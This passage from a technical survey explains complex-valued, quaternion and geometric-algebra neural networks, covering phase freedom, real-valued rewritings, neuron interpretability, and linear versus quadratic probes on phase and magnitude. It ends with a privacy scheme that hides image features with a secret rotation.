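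For some kinds of data, the four parts of a quaternion have a natural meaning. In the colour-image networks that Grassucci and colleagues describe, each quaternion is one pixel, with zero as the real part and red, green and blue as the others. *Quaternion Self-Attention with Shared Scores* (Yamauchi, Nitta and Tamori, 2026) works with speech, and each quaternion holds the magnitude, real part and imaginary part of one frequency at one moment. Text has no such natural grouping. Quaternion language models cut a vector into four segments, so its coordinates are grouped into quaternions only by their position.

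### Real weights, one-sided products and two-sided products

A network can also have quaternion features but real weights. A real weight scales all four parts of a quaternion equally, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. If we rotate all the inputs to such a layer, its outputs rotate in the same way, a property called equivariance.

Most quaternion networks multiply by quaternion weights from one side. Lopez and colleagues put the weight on the left, and Yamauchi and colleagues put it on the right. Changing sides flips the sign of the six blocks, out of sixteen in the table, that connect two different imaginary parts, but it doesn't change the number of parameters.

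One-sided quaternion multiplication is not a rotation in three-dimensional space. For example, the quarter turn given by q = (1 + k)/√2 takes i to j and leaves k unchanged. But multiplying i by q from the left gives (i + j)/√2, which is only half of the turn, and multiplying k by q from the left gives (k − 1)/√2, which has a real part. Multiplying these results by conj(q) from the right completes the turn to j and restores k.

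Two-sided layers compute RqR̄, where q is the input quaternion, R is a learned quaternion of length one and R̄ is its conjugate. The real part of q passes through unchanged and the three imaginary parts rotate together, so the layer keeps the real part separate from the imaginary parts, while one-sided layers mix them. The sign of a learned R has no meaning, because R and −R give the same output.

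Zhong, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Algebra for Neural Networks*, describe several layers of this type. One computes a weighted sum of transformed copies of its input:

T(x) = Σ wᵢ·aᵢ·x·ãᵢ

Here each wᵢ is a real weight, each aᵢ is a learned transformation, and ãᵢ plays the role of the conjugate. We can read each term as a rotation scaled by wᵢ, but the sum of several rotations is usually not a rotation. Individual terms can also stop being rotations during training, because the aᵢ drift away from length one unless the training code keeps resetting their length.

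Researchers have also built networks on other number systems. Tessarines have four parts, like quaternions, but their multiplication commutes. Dual quaternions have eight parts and can represent a rotation and a shift in position together.

### Geometric-algebra networks

Geometric algebra extends quaternions. In three dimensions it has three basis vectors, e₁, e₂ and e₃. Each squares to 1, and the product of any two changes sign when their order is swapped, so e₁e₂ = −e₂e₁. Multiplying them in all combinations gives numbers with eight parts, called multivectors: one ordinary number, three directions, three planes and one volume. The planes, such as e₁e₂, square to −1, and together with the ordinary numbers they multiply exactly as quaternions do.

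The Geometric Algebra Transformer, or GATr, uses multivectors with 16 parts, which can also represent points and shifts in position. Its linear layers have real weights, with a separate weight for each kind of part. Its activation function multiplies the whole multivector by a number computed from its scalar part. Like modReLU in complex networks, this rescales the feature without rotating it, although here the factor can be negative. Attention scores come from an inner product that doesn't change under rotation.

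Zhong and colleagues reviewed about 80 papers on such networks and found the best evidence of benefits in problems with explicit geometry. For example, GATr kept its accuracy when researchers shifted simulated systems of moving bodies to new positions, while networks without built-in equivariance did much worse. Of eight benchmark settings, they rated the evidence as moderate in five, preliminary in three and strong in none. They call interpretability the least established benefit. Some researchers argue that features representing rotations or planes are easier to inspect than unconstrained ones, but no controlled benchmark exists for this. Activations can also collapse onto a few of the available parts, so a trained network may not use a part that has a clear geometric meaning.

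Recent transformers of this kind mostly handle physical scenes. *Efficient Equivariant Transformer for Self-Driving Agent Modeling* (2026) uses eight-part multivectors to model traffic in two dimensions. *Soft Geometric Inductive Bias for Object Centric Dynamics* (2025) compares two geometric-algebra transformers with an ordinary transformer on 4,096 and 16,384 driving scenarios.

*Composing Linear Layers from Irreducibles* (Pence, Yamada and Singh, 2025) uses geometric algebra to replace the matrices that produce queries, keys and values in language models with products of rotations. The number of parameters then grows with (log d)² instead of d², where d is the width of the layer. The replacements performed about as well as two other compressed forms. The rest of the model still uses ordinary real vectors.

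### Learning the multiplication rule

Quaternion layers fix the multiplication rule in advance. Zhang, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fully-Connected Layers with Quaternions*, made the rule part of what the network learns. Their parameterised hypercomplex layer builds its weight matrix as a sum of n terms:

W = Σ Aᵢ ⊗ Fᵢ

The Aᵢ are small n by n matrices that together encode the multiplication rule. Each Fᵢ is a larger matrix of ordinary weights. The Kronecker product ⊗ replaces every entry of Aᵢ with a copy of Fᵢ multiplied by that entry.

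With n = 2, we can recover complex multiplication by choosing

A₁ = [1, 0; 0, 1] and A₂ = [0, −1; 1, 0]

The semicolons separate rows. The sum is then

W = [F₁, −F₂; F₂, F₁]

Applied to an input with real part x and imaginary part y, this gives F₁x − F₂y and F₂x + F₁y, the real and imaginary parts of the output of a complex layer with weight F₁ + iF₂. With n = 4, four suitably chosen matrices containing only 0, 1 and −1 give the quaternion multiplication table in the same way.

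For a layer with d inputs and k outputs, the Fᵢ contain kd/n numbers and the Aᵢ contain n³. With 512 inputs, 2,048 outputs and n = 4, the layer has 262,144 weights plus 64 numbers for the multiplication rule. With n = 16, the total falls to 69,632, about a fifteenth of the number in a real-valued layer. Grassucci and colleagues used the same construction for convolutions, including n = 3 for colour images, which then need no empty fourth channel. On ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, their network with 9.6 million parameters reached 68.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.0 per cent for a real-valued network with 25.7 million.

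These layers can also be used in an otherwise real-valued network. *Hypercomplex Multimodal Emotion Recognition from EEG and Peripheral Physiological Signals* (Lopez, Chiarantano and colleagues, 2023) uses real-valued layers to process brain, heart, skin and eye recordings separately, then combines the four results in layers with n = 4. At the input to these layers, the four parts correspond to the four sensors, and nothing about them suggests a rotation.

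### When a learned rule has no phase

Learned matrices don't have to describe complex numbers or quaternions. With n = 2 and A₁ left as above, changing A₂ to [0, 1; 1, 0] gives hyperbolic numbers, whose extra unit squares to 1. Multiplying an activation by a hyperbolic number scales the sum and difference of its two parts by separate real factors, so it doesn't rotate the activation. Choosing A₁ = [1, 0; 0, 0] and A₂ = [0, 0; 0, 1] gives two real channels that never interact. A researcher could still calculate an angle from the two parts of an activation in either network, but the layer's multiplication would not add angles, so the angle would not behave as a phase.

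The learned rule may not define a hypercomplex number system. *Universal Approximation Theorem for Vector- and Hypercomplex-Valued Neural Networks* (2024) requires such a system to have an identity, a number that leaves every number unchanged when multiplied on either side. *Understanding Vector-Valued Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a learned multiplication may lack one. This happens in one of Grassucci and colleagues' demonstrations, where the weights have no real part, so the correct A₁ is zero and the other three matrices can't combine to give the identity.

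Vieira Neto and Valle add a condition called non-degeneracy, which requires certain matrices derived from the multiplication table to be invertible. This condition guarantees that networks built on the algebra can approximate a very wide range of functions, and quaternions satisfy it. Ordinary training doesn't force a learned multiplication rule to meet either condition.

For n = 3, no choice of matrices gives a full counterpart of magnitude and phase, because only numbers with one, two, four or eight parts have a multiplication in which the length of a product equals the product of the lengths. Each layer also learns its own matrices, so neighbouring layers may use different multiplication rules.

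The learned matrices alone are not enough to identify the rule, because different matrices can describe the same one. For example, if I is the identity and J is the A₂ of complex multiplication, a layer with A₁ = I + J and A₂ = I − J can produce exactly the same weight matrices as the textbook version, with different values in F₁ and F₂. For n = 2, if A₁ is invertible, the eigenvalues of A₁⁻¹A₂ are a better test. If they are not real, the layer multiplies by complex numbers in suitable coordinates, which may differ between input and output. If they are real and different, the layer separates into two real channels.

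No published study appears to have examined the Aᵢ that networks learn on real tasks. Lopez et al. examined individual neurons in image networks with learned rules, but not the rules themselves. Zhang et al. and Grassucci et al. both trained layers on artificial data made with the Hamilton product, and the error fell to about zero. These experiments show that a layer can learn the quaternion rule when the data follows it exactly, but not which rule it learns from photographs or text.

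Accuracy gives only indirect evidence. Zhang and colleagues compared translation models with 11 million parameters, and the learned rule with n = 4 beat the fixed quaternion rule on six of seven language pairs. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. On German to English, the learned-rule model scored 35.5, the quaternion model 32.8, and a real-valued model four times the size 36.7. Grassucci and colleagues compared versions of VGG16, an image network, with 7.6 million parameters each. On small photographs, the learned rule with n = 2 reached 86.5 per cent accuracy and the fixed complex rule 76.9 per cent.

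These results don't show that the networks found something better than complex or quaternion multiplication. The gap between the learned and complex rules disappeared when Grassucci and colleagues used ResNet18 instead of VGG16. They also tested a learned rule with n = 1, where A₁ is a single number and the layer can compute exactly what a real layer can. It scored 93.8 per cent on house numbers, while the real network scored 90.5. This difference must come from initialisation, other training details or chance, so similar gaps elsewhere are weak evidence about the rule.

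### Quaternion transformers and their size

Early quaternion transformers had four attention patterns in each head. A 2019 design by Tay and colleagues multiplied queries and keys as quaternions and applied softmax separately to each of the four parts of the result. Yamauchi and colleagues examined a trained speech model of this kind. On average, two patterns in the same head gave their highest weight to the same position only 3.83 per cent of the time, against 0.63 per cent by chance, so anyone interpreting such a head would need to look at all four.

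Yamauchi and colleagues replaced the four attention patterns with one. Their attention score is the real part of the product of the query and the conjugated key, as in most complex-valued transformers. This made little difference to quality. On a test of sentiment in film reviews, the new design got 81.0 per cent and the old one 81.1.

The quaternion speech models have only 0.62 and 0.80 million parameters. The larger one scored 3.18 on PESQ, an estimate of speech quality, while a real-valued model with four times as many parameters scored 3.25. The quaternion model ran at less than half the real-valued model's speed on a graphics processor. It divides each quaternion in a query or key by its length, so only the direction depends on the input. Dividing complex numbers by their lengths made Vishwakarma and Agostino's language model repeat itself, but the equivalent step did no obvious harm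 in the speech model.

Barmase's language model appears to be the largest quaternion transformer so far, with 109.5 million parameters and 6 billion tokens of training text. Its perplexity on educational web pages was 28.74, close to the 28.33 of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 124.4 million parameters. The quaternion model had an advantage in this comparison because much of its training text came from the same collection as the test text.

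A smaller experiment by Barmase better isolates the effect of quaternion weights. It trained real and quaternion versions of one eight-layer design for 3,000 steps. The quaternion version had half as many parameters outside its word embeddings. It was slightly behind after 1,000 steps and level after 2,000, and it finished with a perplexity of 169.7, against 175.1 for the real version. Both models had barely begun to learn at perplexities this high, so the result may not hold over longer training.

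These networks are all far smaller than current language models. Even iFairy, with 1.3 billion complex weights, is about twelve times the size of Barmase's model. Barmase's model uses quaternion weights only in the feed-forward layers and keeps attention real-valued. Judging by the dimensions of those layers, the quaternion matrices contain about 24 million of the model's 109.5 million parameters.

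## Rewriting a complex or quaternion network as a real one

Because complex and quaternion layers correspond to patterned real matrices, we can rewrite these networks as real ones. For a complex network, we write each complex number as two real numbers and each complex weight as a small real matrix. The resulting network is twice as wide, and any tool built for real networks will run on it. If the complex network is nothing more than this real network, then probes, sparse autoencoders, attribution and circuit analysis all transfer, and complex numbers are just a compact notation for repeated weights.

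### Two real numbers for each complex one

The complex weight a + bi becomes the real matrix [a, −b; b, a], where the semicolon separates the rows. For example, to compute (1 + 2i)(3 − i), we write the weight 1 + 2i as [1, −2; 2, 1] and the input 3 − i as the pair (3, −1). The first row gives 1·3 + (−2)·(−1) = 5 and the second gives 2·3 + 1·(−1) = 5. The pair (5, 5) represents 5 + 5i, which matches the result of multiplying the complex numbers directly.

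The pattern also holds when layers follow one another. Multiplying the matrices for both numbers gives [5, −5; 5, 5], the matrix for 5 + 5i. For quaternions, each weight becomes a four-by-four real matrix with the sign pattern of the Hamilton product, and the network becomes four times as wide.

Activation functions can also be rewritten as real functions. Complex ReLU becomes ordinary ReLU on twice as many coordinates, so a complex network that uses it is exactly a real ReLU network with repeated weights. modReLU becomes a function that takes a pair of coordinates, computes √(x² + y²), and scales both by the same factor. Such a function is unusual in a real network but causes no technical difficulty.

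Rewriting a complex or quaternion network as a real one lets tools built for real networks run on it. The rewritten network gives the same output for every input, so a method that looks only at inputs and outputs gets the same results on both versions. It is harder to determine whether a tool's output is faithful, because the list of real numbers no longer shows which coordinates belong together or which rotations leave the network unchanged.

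### Losing track of the pairs

Software often stores all the real parts of a layer first, then all the imaginary parts. In a layer of 1,000 complex units, coordinates 7 and 1,007 are then the two parts of the same unit. A plain list of 2,000 numbers doesn't record this pairing, so a tool that receives only the list may rank, name or switch off coordinate 7 separately from coordinate 1,007.

Setting only one of the two real numbers in a pair to zero can be misleading. Suppose a unit's activation is 3 − 4i, with magnitude 5 and a phase of about −53°. Setting the real part to zero leaves −4i, which has magnitude 4 and phase −90°. If the phase represents which feature in a family is present, an experiment meant to remove a feature mostly replaces it with another.

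A researcher can recover the pairing from the weights, where each value appears twice in the positions that the pattern requires. But they have to know to look for it, and most tools for reading activations don't use the weights.

### Phase freedom

The rotations are a bigger problem. Consider one unit in a complex layer. From its inputs x, it computes z = w·x + c, where w contains the incoming weights and c is the offset. It then applies a phase-preserving activation,

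σ(z) = g(|z|)·z

where g gives a real number that depends only on the magnitude. The next layer receives v·σ(z), where v contains the outgoing weights.

Now we rotate the incoming weights and the offset by an angle α. The unit computes

z′ = e^(iα)w·x + e^(iα)c = e^(iα)z

Rotation doesn't change the magnitude, so g(|z′|) = g(|z|), and the activation turns by the same angle:

σ(z′) = g(|z|)·e^(iα)z = e^(iα)σ(z)

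If we rotate the outgoing weights by −α, the two rotations cancel:

e^(−iα)v·σ(z′) = v·σ(z)

The next layer receives the same input as before. Each hidden unit can have its own α, so a layer of 1,000 units has 1,000 angles that we can set freely without changing the training loss.

Some real networks have a small version of this freedom, limited to sign flips instead of rotations through any angle. With an activation such as tanh, for which σ(−z) = −σ(z), we can flip the sign of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights without changing the network's outputs.

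A unit's magnitude and the change in its phase from one input to another don't depend on these choices, but the difference between two units' phases on the same input does. If one unit is at 70° and its neighbour at 10°, rotating the first unit's weights alone can change the 60° gap to any other angle. Queries and keys are an exception, because the attention score compares their phases directly. We have to rotate a query component and the matching key component together to leave the score unchanged, so the angle between them doesn't depend on these choices.

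If a quaternion unit's weights multiply its inputs from the left and its activation changes only the length of the quaternion it receives, we can use any quaternion p of length one in place of e^(iα). The incoming weights become p·w and the outgoing weights become v·conj(p). Choosing p takes three angles for each unit, compared with one for a complex unit.

### When the axes have a meaning

A split activation breaks phase freedom. For example, a unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 passes on the input 1 + i unchanged, because both parts are positive and complex ReLU keeps them. If we rotate the incoming weight to i and the outgoing weight to −i, the unit computes i(1 + i) = −1 + i. Complex ReLU sets the negative real part to zero, leaving i, and the outgoing weight turns this into −i·i = 1. The next layer receives 1 instead of 1 + i, so the rotation has changed what the network computes.

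In a network with this activation, the function bends only where the real or imaginary part of a hidden unit crosses zero. The real part therefore doesn't depend on how someone chose to write down the weights, though a person may still be unable to interpret it.

Some activations allow only a limited set of rotations. Applying tanh separately to the real and imaginary parts still allows quarter turns, which only swap the parts and change a sign. One layer in the ComVo vocoder rounds phases to 128 evenly spaced angles. On its own, this rounding would allow rotations in steps of about 2.8°, but ComVo also uses a split activation that rules these out.

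Two complex language models can need different treatment. The real part of a hidden unit in iFairy is meaningful to study because the model uses a split activation, whereas in Phase-Associative Memory, which uses modReLU, it depends on an arbitrary angle.

### Both kinds of gating in one transformer

*Fourier Transformers for Latent Crystallographic Diffusion and Generative Modeling* (Duersch, Veillon and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare comparison of the two kinds of activation in the same design, a transformer that generates crystals. The model represents a crystal by complex Fourier coefficients instead of atomic positions. Phase has a physical meaning in this data because moving all the atoms by the same amount changes the coefficients' phases but not their magnitudes.

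Their feed-forward layers use gates, which multiply each activation by a number that depends on the input. The baseline has separate gates for the real and imaginary parts. The alternative computes one real gate per unit and multiplies the whole complex number by it. This preserves the phase, except when the gate is slightly negative, which shifts the phase by 180°.

The alternative gate depends on the real and imaginary parts of the layer's input, not only on magnitudes, so rotating the input can change the gate's value. Phase freedom still holds because the gate has its own weights, and we can rotate the weights on either side of a hidden unit without changing the gate's weights.

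Switching to the phase-preserving gate lowered the training loss from 0.390 to 0.346 with four other design options turned off, and from 0.512 to 0.472 with all four turned on. Each figure comes from one run of 80,000 steps. One of the other options, an offset in the feed-forward layers, lowered the loss by 0.104 in one setting and raised it by 0.070 in another, so a difference of 0.04 is at most weak evidence that the gate helps. The two gates also differ in how they are computed, so some of the gain may be unrelated to phase.

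The size of the gain hardly matters for interpretability. The two versions perform about equally well, but the real part of a hidden unit is a definite quantity in one and arbitrary in the other. A tool applied to the real rewriting would run on either version without flagging this difference.

### Rotating the data instead of the weights

Phase freedom is easy to confuse with a stronger property. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Global Rotation Equivariant Phase Modeling for Speech Enhancement with Deep Magnitude-Phase Interaction*, built a network that cleans up recorded speech, with one stream of real activations for magnitude and one stream of complex activations for phase. The phase stream is equivariant, so turning all its inputs by an angle θ turns all its outputs by θ:

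F(e^(iθ)x) = e^(iθ)F(x)

Equivariance describes how a network responds to different data, while phase freedom means that different weights can compute the same thing. A complex layer with a fixed offset has phase freedom but isn't equivariant. If we rotate only its input, the offset stays where it was, so the output doesn't simply rotate with the input. The layer still has phase freedom because we can rotate the offset along with the incoming weights.

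Shifting the phase of every frequency in a speech signal by the same angle changes the shape of the waveform, but listeners can't hear the difference, so the network doesn't need a preferred direction. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore removed all offsets from the phase stream and built its nonlinearities from real factors that don't change under rotation, such as magnitudes. Because the gates depend on magnitudes and the complex layers have no offsets, each unit in the phase stream also has its own phase freedom.

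They tested the design by giving the network clean magnitudes with every phase set to zero and having it reconstruct the phases. The average error was 8.47 degrees. Gating the real and imaginary parts separately in the feed-forward layers raised the error to 9.67 degrees. In another version, they flipped the sign of the real part of each query, so the phase part of the attention score depended on the sum of the query's and key's phases instead of their difference. The error in that version was 9.16 degrees.

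Estimated speech quality hardly changed in any of these versions. On a harder task that combined noise, echo and missing high frequencies, separate gating mattered less, raising the phase error only from 28.4 to 28.7. But the altered queries raised it to 30.2 and lowered estimated speech quality on PESQ from 2.21 to 2.04. Breaking the symmetry increased the phase error on both tasks, and the size of the increase depended on which part of the network was changed.

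Wang, Li and colleagues also plotted one attention map from the trained network, for a sustained vowel-like sound. The part of the score that came from magnitudes formed a grid that followed the harmonics of the voice. Phase freedom could change a plot of the real part of one channel, but it doesn't affect a plot like this one, because the score stays the same when we rotate a query component and its key component together.

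### Single neurons

Researchers have recently returned to studying single neurons to interpret language models, so the status of the real part matters in practice. A neuron here is one hidden unit in a feed-forward layer. Many had given up on neurons because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In the best-known example, a neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

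In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped publish some of the original examples. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

Cammarata roughly counts neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 per cent have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the count depends on how many weak activations one includes and what qualifies as one job.

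*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings is understood. These criticisms don't directly contradict the count, because a neuron can have a clear function even if no one understands how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer.

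*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) provides more systematic evidence. In a larger Qwen model, switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each step raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron tested. From the description alone, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, but a model could also use the descriptions to simulate strong activations well enough to undo much of the damage from removing the neuron.

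inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. With the same 2.9 per cent limit on the rise in loss, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell as models grew, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if every neuron is readable, explaining one prediction takes more reading in a larger model.

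At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the Gospel of John. An automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention "John".

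All these results come from real-valued networks, where a neuron's activation is a single real number. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that such a neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the running total that the layers share, so its contribution always lies on one line.

A complex unit's contribution lies in a plane. If its activation is p + iq and its outgoing weights are v = v_r + i·v_i, the real rewriting of its contribution is

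p·(v_r, v_i) + q·(−v_i, v_r)

The two vectors in brackets have equal length and are perpendicular, and the phase determines how they combine. Phase freedom lets us rotate this pair of vectors within their plane, as long as we rotate p and q to match. The plane stays fixed, so the whole complex unit is the natural counterpart of a neuron.

Reading only the real part of a unit can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose a unit with a phase-preserving activation always has magnitude 1, with a phase of 0° for cats, 90° for dogs, 180° for cars and 270° for birds. Its real part is 1 for cats, −1 for cars and 0 for the other two, so positive values seem to indicate cats and negative values cars. If we rotate the weights so that every phase moves by 45°, the real part becomes about 0.7 for cats and birds and −0.7 for dogs and cars. Each sign now seems to indicate two unrelated classes, although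 the network still computes the same function.

If an audit of a modReLU network treats real and imaginary parts as separate neurons, whether those neurons look clean or muddled could therefore depend on arbitrary angles. A better audit would sort each unit's inputs by magnitude and then arrange the strongest by phase. Cammarata's separate treatment of the two poles is a simple case of this, since a nonzero real number has only two possible phases, 0° and 180°.

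Networks with split activations are closer to real-valued ones because each part of a hidden unit passes through the activation separately, so the findings about neurons may well carry over to the parts. But the parts of a unit share their weights. Apart from the bias, the imaginary part responds to an input as the real part would to the same input rotated by −90°. We should therefore expect the parts of a unit to have related roles, whereas neurons in an ordinary layer are free to differ. There seems to be no published audit of this on a complex-valued network.

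### Writing a real layer in complex form

The rewriting also works in reverse, which is a warning against reading too much into complex notation. Take any real layer with an even number of inputs and outputs, and pair up the coordinates. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairy2i*, prove that we can always write the layer as a widely linear map,

y = Wz + V·conj(z)

and that for a given pairing, W and V are unique. If the real matrix has the blocks R₁₁, R₁₂, R₂₁ and R₂₂, then

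W = ½(R₁₁ + R₂₂) + ½i(R₂₁ − R₁₂)

V = ½(R₁₁ − R₂₂) + ½i(R₁₂ + R₂₁)

For example, the matrix [3, 1; 2, 4] gives W = 3.5 + 0.5i and V = −0.5 + 1.5i. The input (1, 0) is the complex number 1, and the formula returns W + V = 3 + 2i, which matches the matrix's first column. The input (0, 1) is i, and the formula returns 1 + 4i, which matches the second column.

Wang, Tan and colleagues used this result to compress existing real-valued language models. Before compression, the complex version computes exactly what the original did. Its weights are complex, and every activation has a magnitude and a phase. But nobody trained the model to use phase, and the phases depend on which coordinates are paired. In the vector (3, 4, 0, 5), the first coordinate has a phase of about 53° if we pair it with the second, 0° with the third and about 59° with the fourth. There are 105 ways to pair up eight coordinates,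 and a language model's vectors have thousands of coordinates.

Phase has a meaning only if something in the network singles out the pairs. A phase-preserving activation does this by computing one magnitude from each pair, even if the surrounding layers are widely linear. Phase freedom still holds in that case, except that we rotate a unit's outgoing weights in W by −α and those in V by +α, because V acts on the conjugate, which has the opposite angle.

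The weights can also single out the pairs. In an ordinary complex layer, V is zero, so rotating the input rotates the output by the same angle. In iFairy's layers, which conjugate their input first, W is zero and the output rotates in the opposite direction. If both V and W are nonzero, rotating the input can change the output's magnitude as well as its phase.

This gives a simple test for a proposed pairing. The sum of the squared entries of the real matrix is twice the combined sum for W and V, so we can calculate V's share. In the small example above, it is one sixth. For a large matrix of independent random entries, it would be close to a half under any pairing, because W and V have the same typical size. A share near zero or one shows that the layer respects the pairing. Repeated singular values give a related test that doesn't require choosing the pairs first.

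Passing the test isn't enough if an ordinary ReLU follows. The matrix [1, −2; 2, 1] has V = 0 and rotates every pair by about 63°, but the ReLU then sets each negative coordinate to zero separately, so the angle that reaches the next layer depends on where the axes lie.

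## Linear probes on phase and magnitude

Linear probes are the easiest of the four tools to move to a complex network, because a complex probe with a real output is an ordinary linear probe in different notation. For a unit's activation z = x + iy and a probe weight w = a + bi,

Re(conj(w)·z) = ax + by

For example, if w = 2 + i and z = 3 − 4i, then conj(w)·z = 2 − 11i, which has real part 2. The real formula also gives 2·3 + 1·(−4) = 2. A probe on a whole layer sums one such term per unit, so it has two real weights per unit, like a linear probe on the real rewriting. Each probe of either kind therefore has an exact counterpart of the other kind, with the same accuracy.

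The same holds for quaternions. For an activation q and a probe weight p,

Re(conj(p)·q) = p₀q₀ + p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃

Non-commutative multiplication isn't a problem for linear probes. Swapping the factors doesn't change the real part of a product, so a probe that multiplies from the left is identical to one that multiplies from the right.

The two versions also train identically under the usual penalty on squared weights, because |w|² = a² + b². This does not hold for penalties that push individual weights to zero, which can drop x and keep y in the real version even though both belong to one unit. Penalising |w| instead keeps or drops whole units.

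A probe can also have a complex output, which suits circular properties such as the day of the week. For a weight w = a + bi and an activation z = x + yi, the output conj(w)·z has real part ax + by and imaginary part ay − bx. Both parts use the same two weights, whereas two separate real probes would have four free weights per unit. If the complex probe predicts the day as well as the two real probes do, that is some evidence that the layer represents the days by rotation and doesn't use the real and imaginary parts of its activations as unrelated channels.

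Phase freedom does a linear probe no harm. If we rotate a unit by the same angle α for every input, rotating its probe weight by α cancels the effect:

conj(e^(iα)w)·e^(iα)z = conj(w)·z

Retraining the probe on the rotated activations gives these new weights. The probe's accuracy and |w| are therefore properties of the model, but the angle of w depends on an arbitrary choice of weights.

### When the phase changes from input to input

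A linear probe can't correct for a rotation that differs from one input to the next. Such rotations can easily occur in signals, since the phase of a radio wave depends on when the recording starts.

Suppose two units have the activations

z₁ = e^(iθ) and z₂ = s·e^(iθ)

where θ is a new random angle for each input, and s is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The two arrows point the same way for cats and in opposite directions for dogs, but the pair as a whole can have any orientation. The real rewriting contains four numbers: cos θ, sin θ, s·cos θ and s·sin θ.

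A least-squares probe gives weight to a coordinate only if that coordinate is correlated with the label, either on its own or in combination with the others. The average of s·cos θ is zero because the angle is independent of the label. For the third coordinate, the product with the label is s·(s·cos θ) = cos θ, which also averages to zero. The same is true of the sines, and the four coordinates are uncorrelated with each other. The best weights are therefore all zero, and the probe gives the same output for every input. Logistic regression, the usual alternative, also ends up with zero weights.

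Some linear rules with a threshold do better, though these standard training methods won't find them. For example, Re(z₁ + z₂) is 2·cos θ for cats and 0 for dogs. If we answer "cat" whenever this value is positive, we get every dog and half of the cats right, an accuracy of 75 per cent.

No linear rule can beat this, because every linear rule gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong. For any weights, the scores for each animal are some multiple of a cosine, so they are spread evenly on both sides of zero. If "cat" means a score above the threshold, a threshold of zero or more gets at most half of the cats right, and a threshold below zero gets at most half of the dogs right. Adding noise increases the error, because the dogs' scores are no longer exactly zero.

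Multiplying one activation by the conjugate of the other solves the problem:

Re(z₁·conj(z₂)) = x₁x₂ + y₁y₂ = s

The random angle cancels, and the product gives the label without error.

Linear probes have the same problem with magnitude. Suppose a single unit has magnitude 2 for cats and 1 for dogs, with a random phase. The least-squares weights are again zero, and the best linear threshold rule is right only 67 per cent of the time. The squared magnitude, x² + y², separates the two perfectly.

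In general, a probe needs quadratic terms (products of two coordinates) to read magnitudes and relative phases. One way to supply them is to compute zⱼ·conj(zₖ) for every pair of units and train a linear probe on the results. For a layer of 1,000 complex units, this gives the probe a million numbers as input, compared with 2,000 coordinates for a linear probe trained directly on the activations. The method also works despite phase freedom, because rotating either unit by a fixed angle only multiplies the product by a constant, and the probe's weights can compensate for that.

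### When the probe does the work

A more powerful probe is more likely to compute the answer itself. Suppose one unit is 1 or −1 depending on whether a photograph contains a cat, and another is 1 or −1 depending on whether it was taken outdoors. Their product is 1 if the photograph shows a cat outdoors or an indoor scene without a cat, and −1 otherwise. A quadratic probe could predict this product perfectly even if no part of the network combined the two facts.

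The example with a random angle has the same ambiguity. The activations encode the label only in the relation between two units. The probe compares those units, but later layers may not.

Running the same quadratic probe on the raw input, and on a copy of the network with random weights, shows how well the probe can do without anything the network learned. We can also limit the probe to products that the network itself computes, such as those of queries and keys inside an attention head. The most direct check is to change the network's activations. In the example, we could rotate z₂ by 180° without changing its magnitude and see whether the network's answer switches from "cat" to "dog".

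Sometimes we already know the varying angle, as with the position-dependent rotations of queries and keys, or with recurrent states stored in a rotating frame. We can then undo the rotation and go back to a linear probe, which has far fewer weights.

### Hiding features in a secret phase

In *Interpretable Complex-Valued Neural Networks for Privacy Protection*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used a varying phase to protect private data. They considered a phone that runs the first and last layers of an image network and leaves the middle layers to a server. Someone who intercepts the activations could reconstruct the picture from them or infer things about the person in it.

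In their design, the phone computes a list of real features, a, and combines it with a decoy, b, which contains the features of another image chosen at random. It then rotates the result by a secret angle:

x = e^(iθ)(a + ib)

The server's layers are equivariant, so everything the server computes rotates by the same angle θ. The phone rotates the result by −θ, keeps the real part and runs the last layers.

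If θ is uniformly random, a linear probe on x fails for the same reason as in the cats and dogs example. But a random phase hides very little without the decoy. If b were zero, every unit would have phase θ or θ + 180°, so an attacker could read θ from any one unit, apart from a possible error of 180°. With the decoy, the conjugate product of two units has the real part aⱼaₖ + bⱼbₖ, which mixes the two images. A quadratic probe might still find traces of the real image, but it would also find traces of the decoy.

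Xiang and colleagues added a third protection, adversarial training. They trained a second network to distinguish the real features from those someone would get by using the wrong angle, and trained the phone's layers to make the two look alike.

Xiang and colleagues attacked the design by training another network to judge whether a set of features looked genuine, then using it to pick the most plausible angle. In the follow-up work described below, the attacker's average error was between 45° and 49° for ten of eleven networks. Random guessing would give 90°, so the attacker apparently learned something about the angle. For the eleventh network, a bird classifier, the average error was 89°. The classifier itself was wrong 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 63.5 per cent for a similar real-valued network, so its features may have contained little for the attacker to find.

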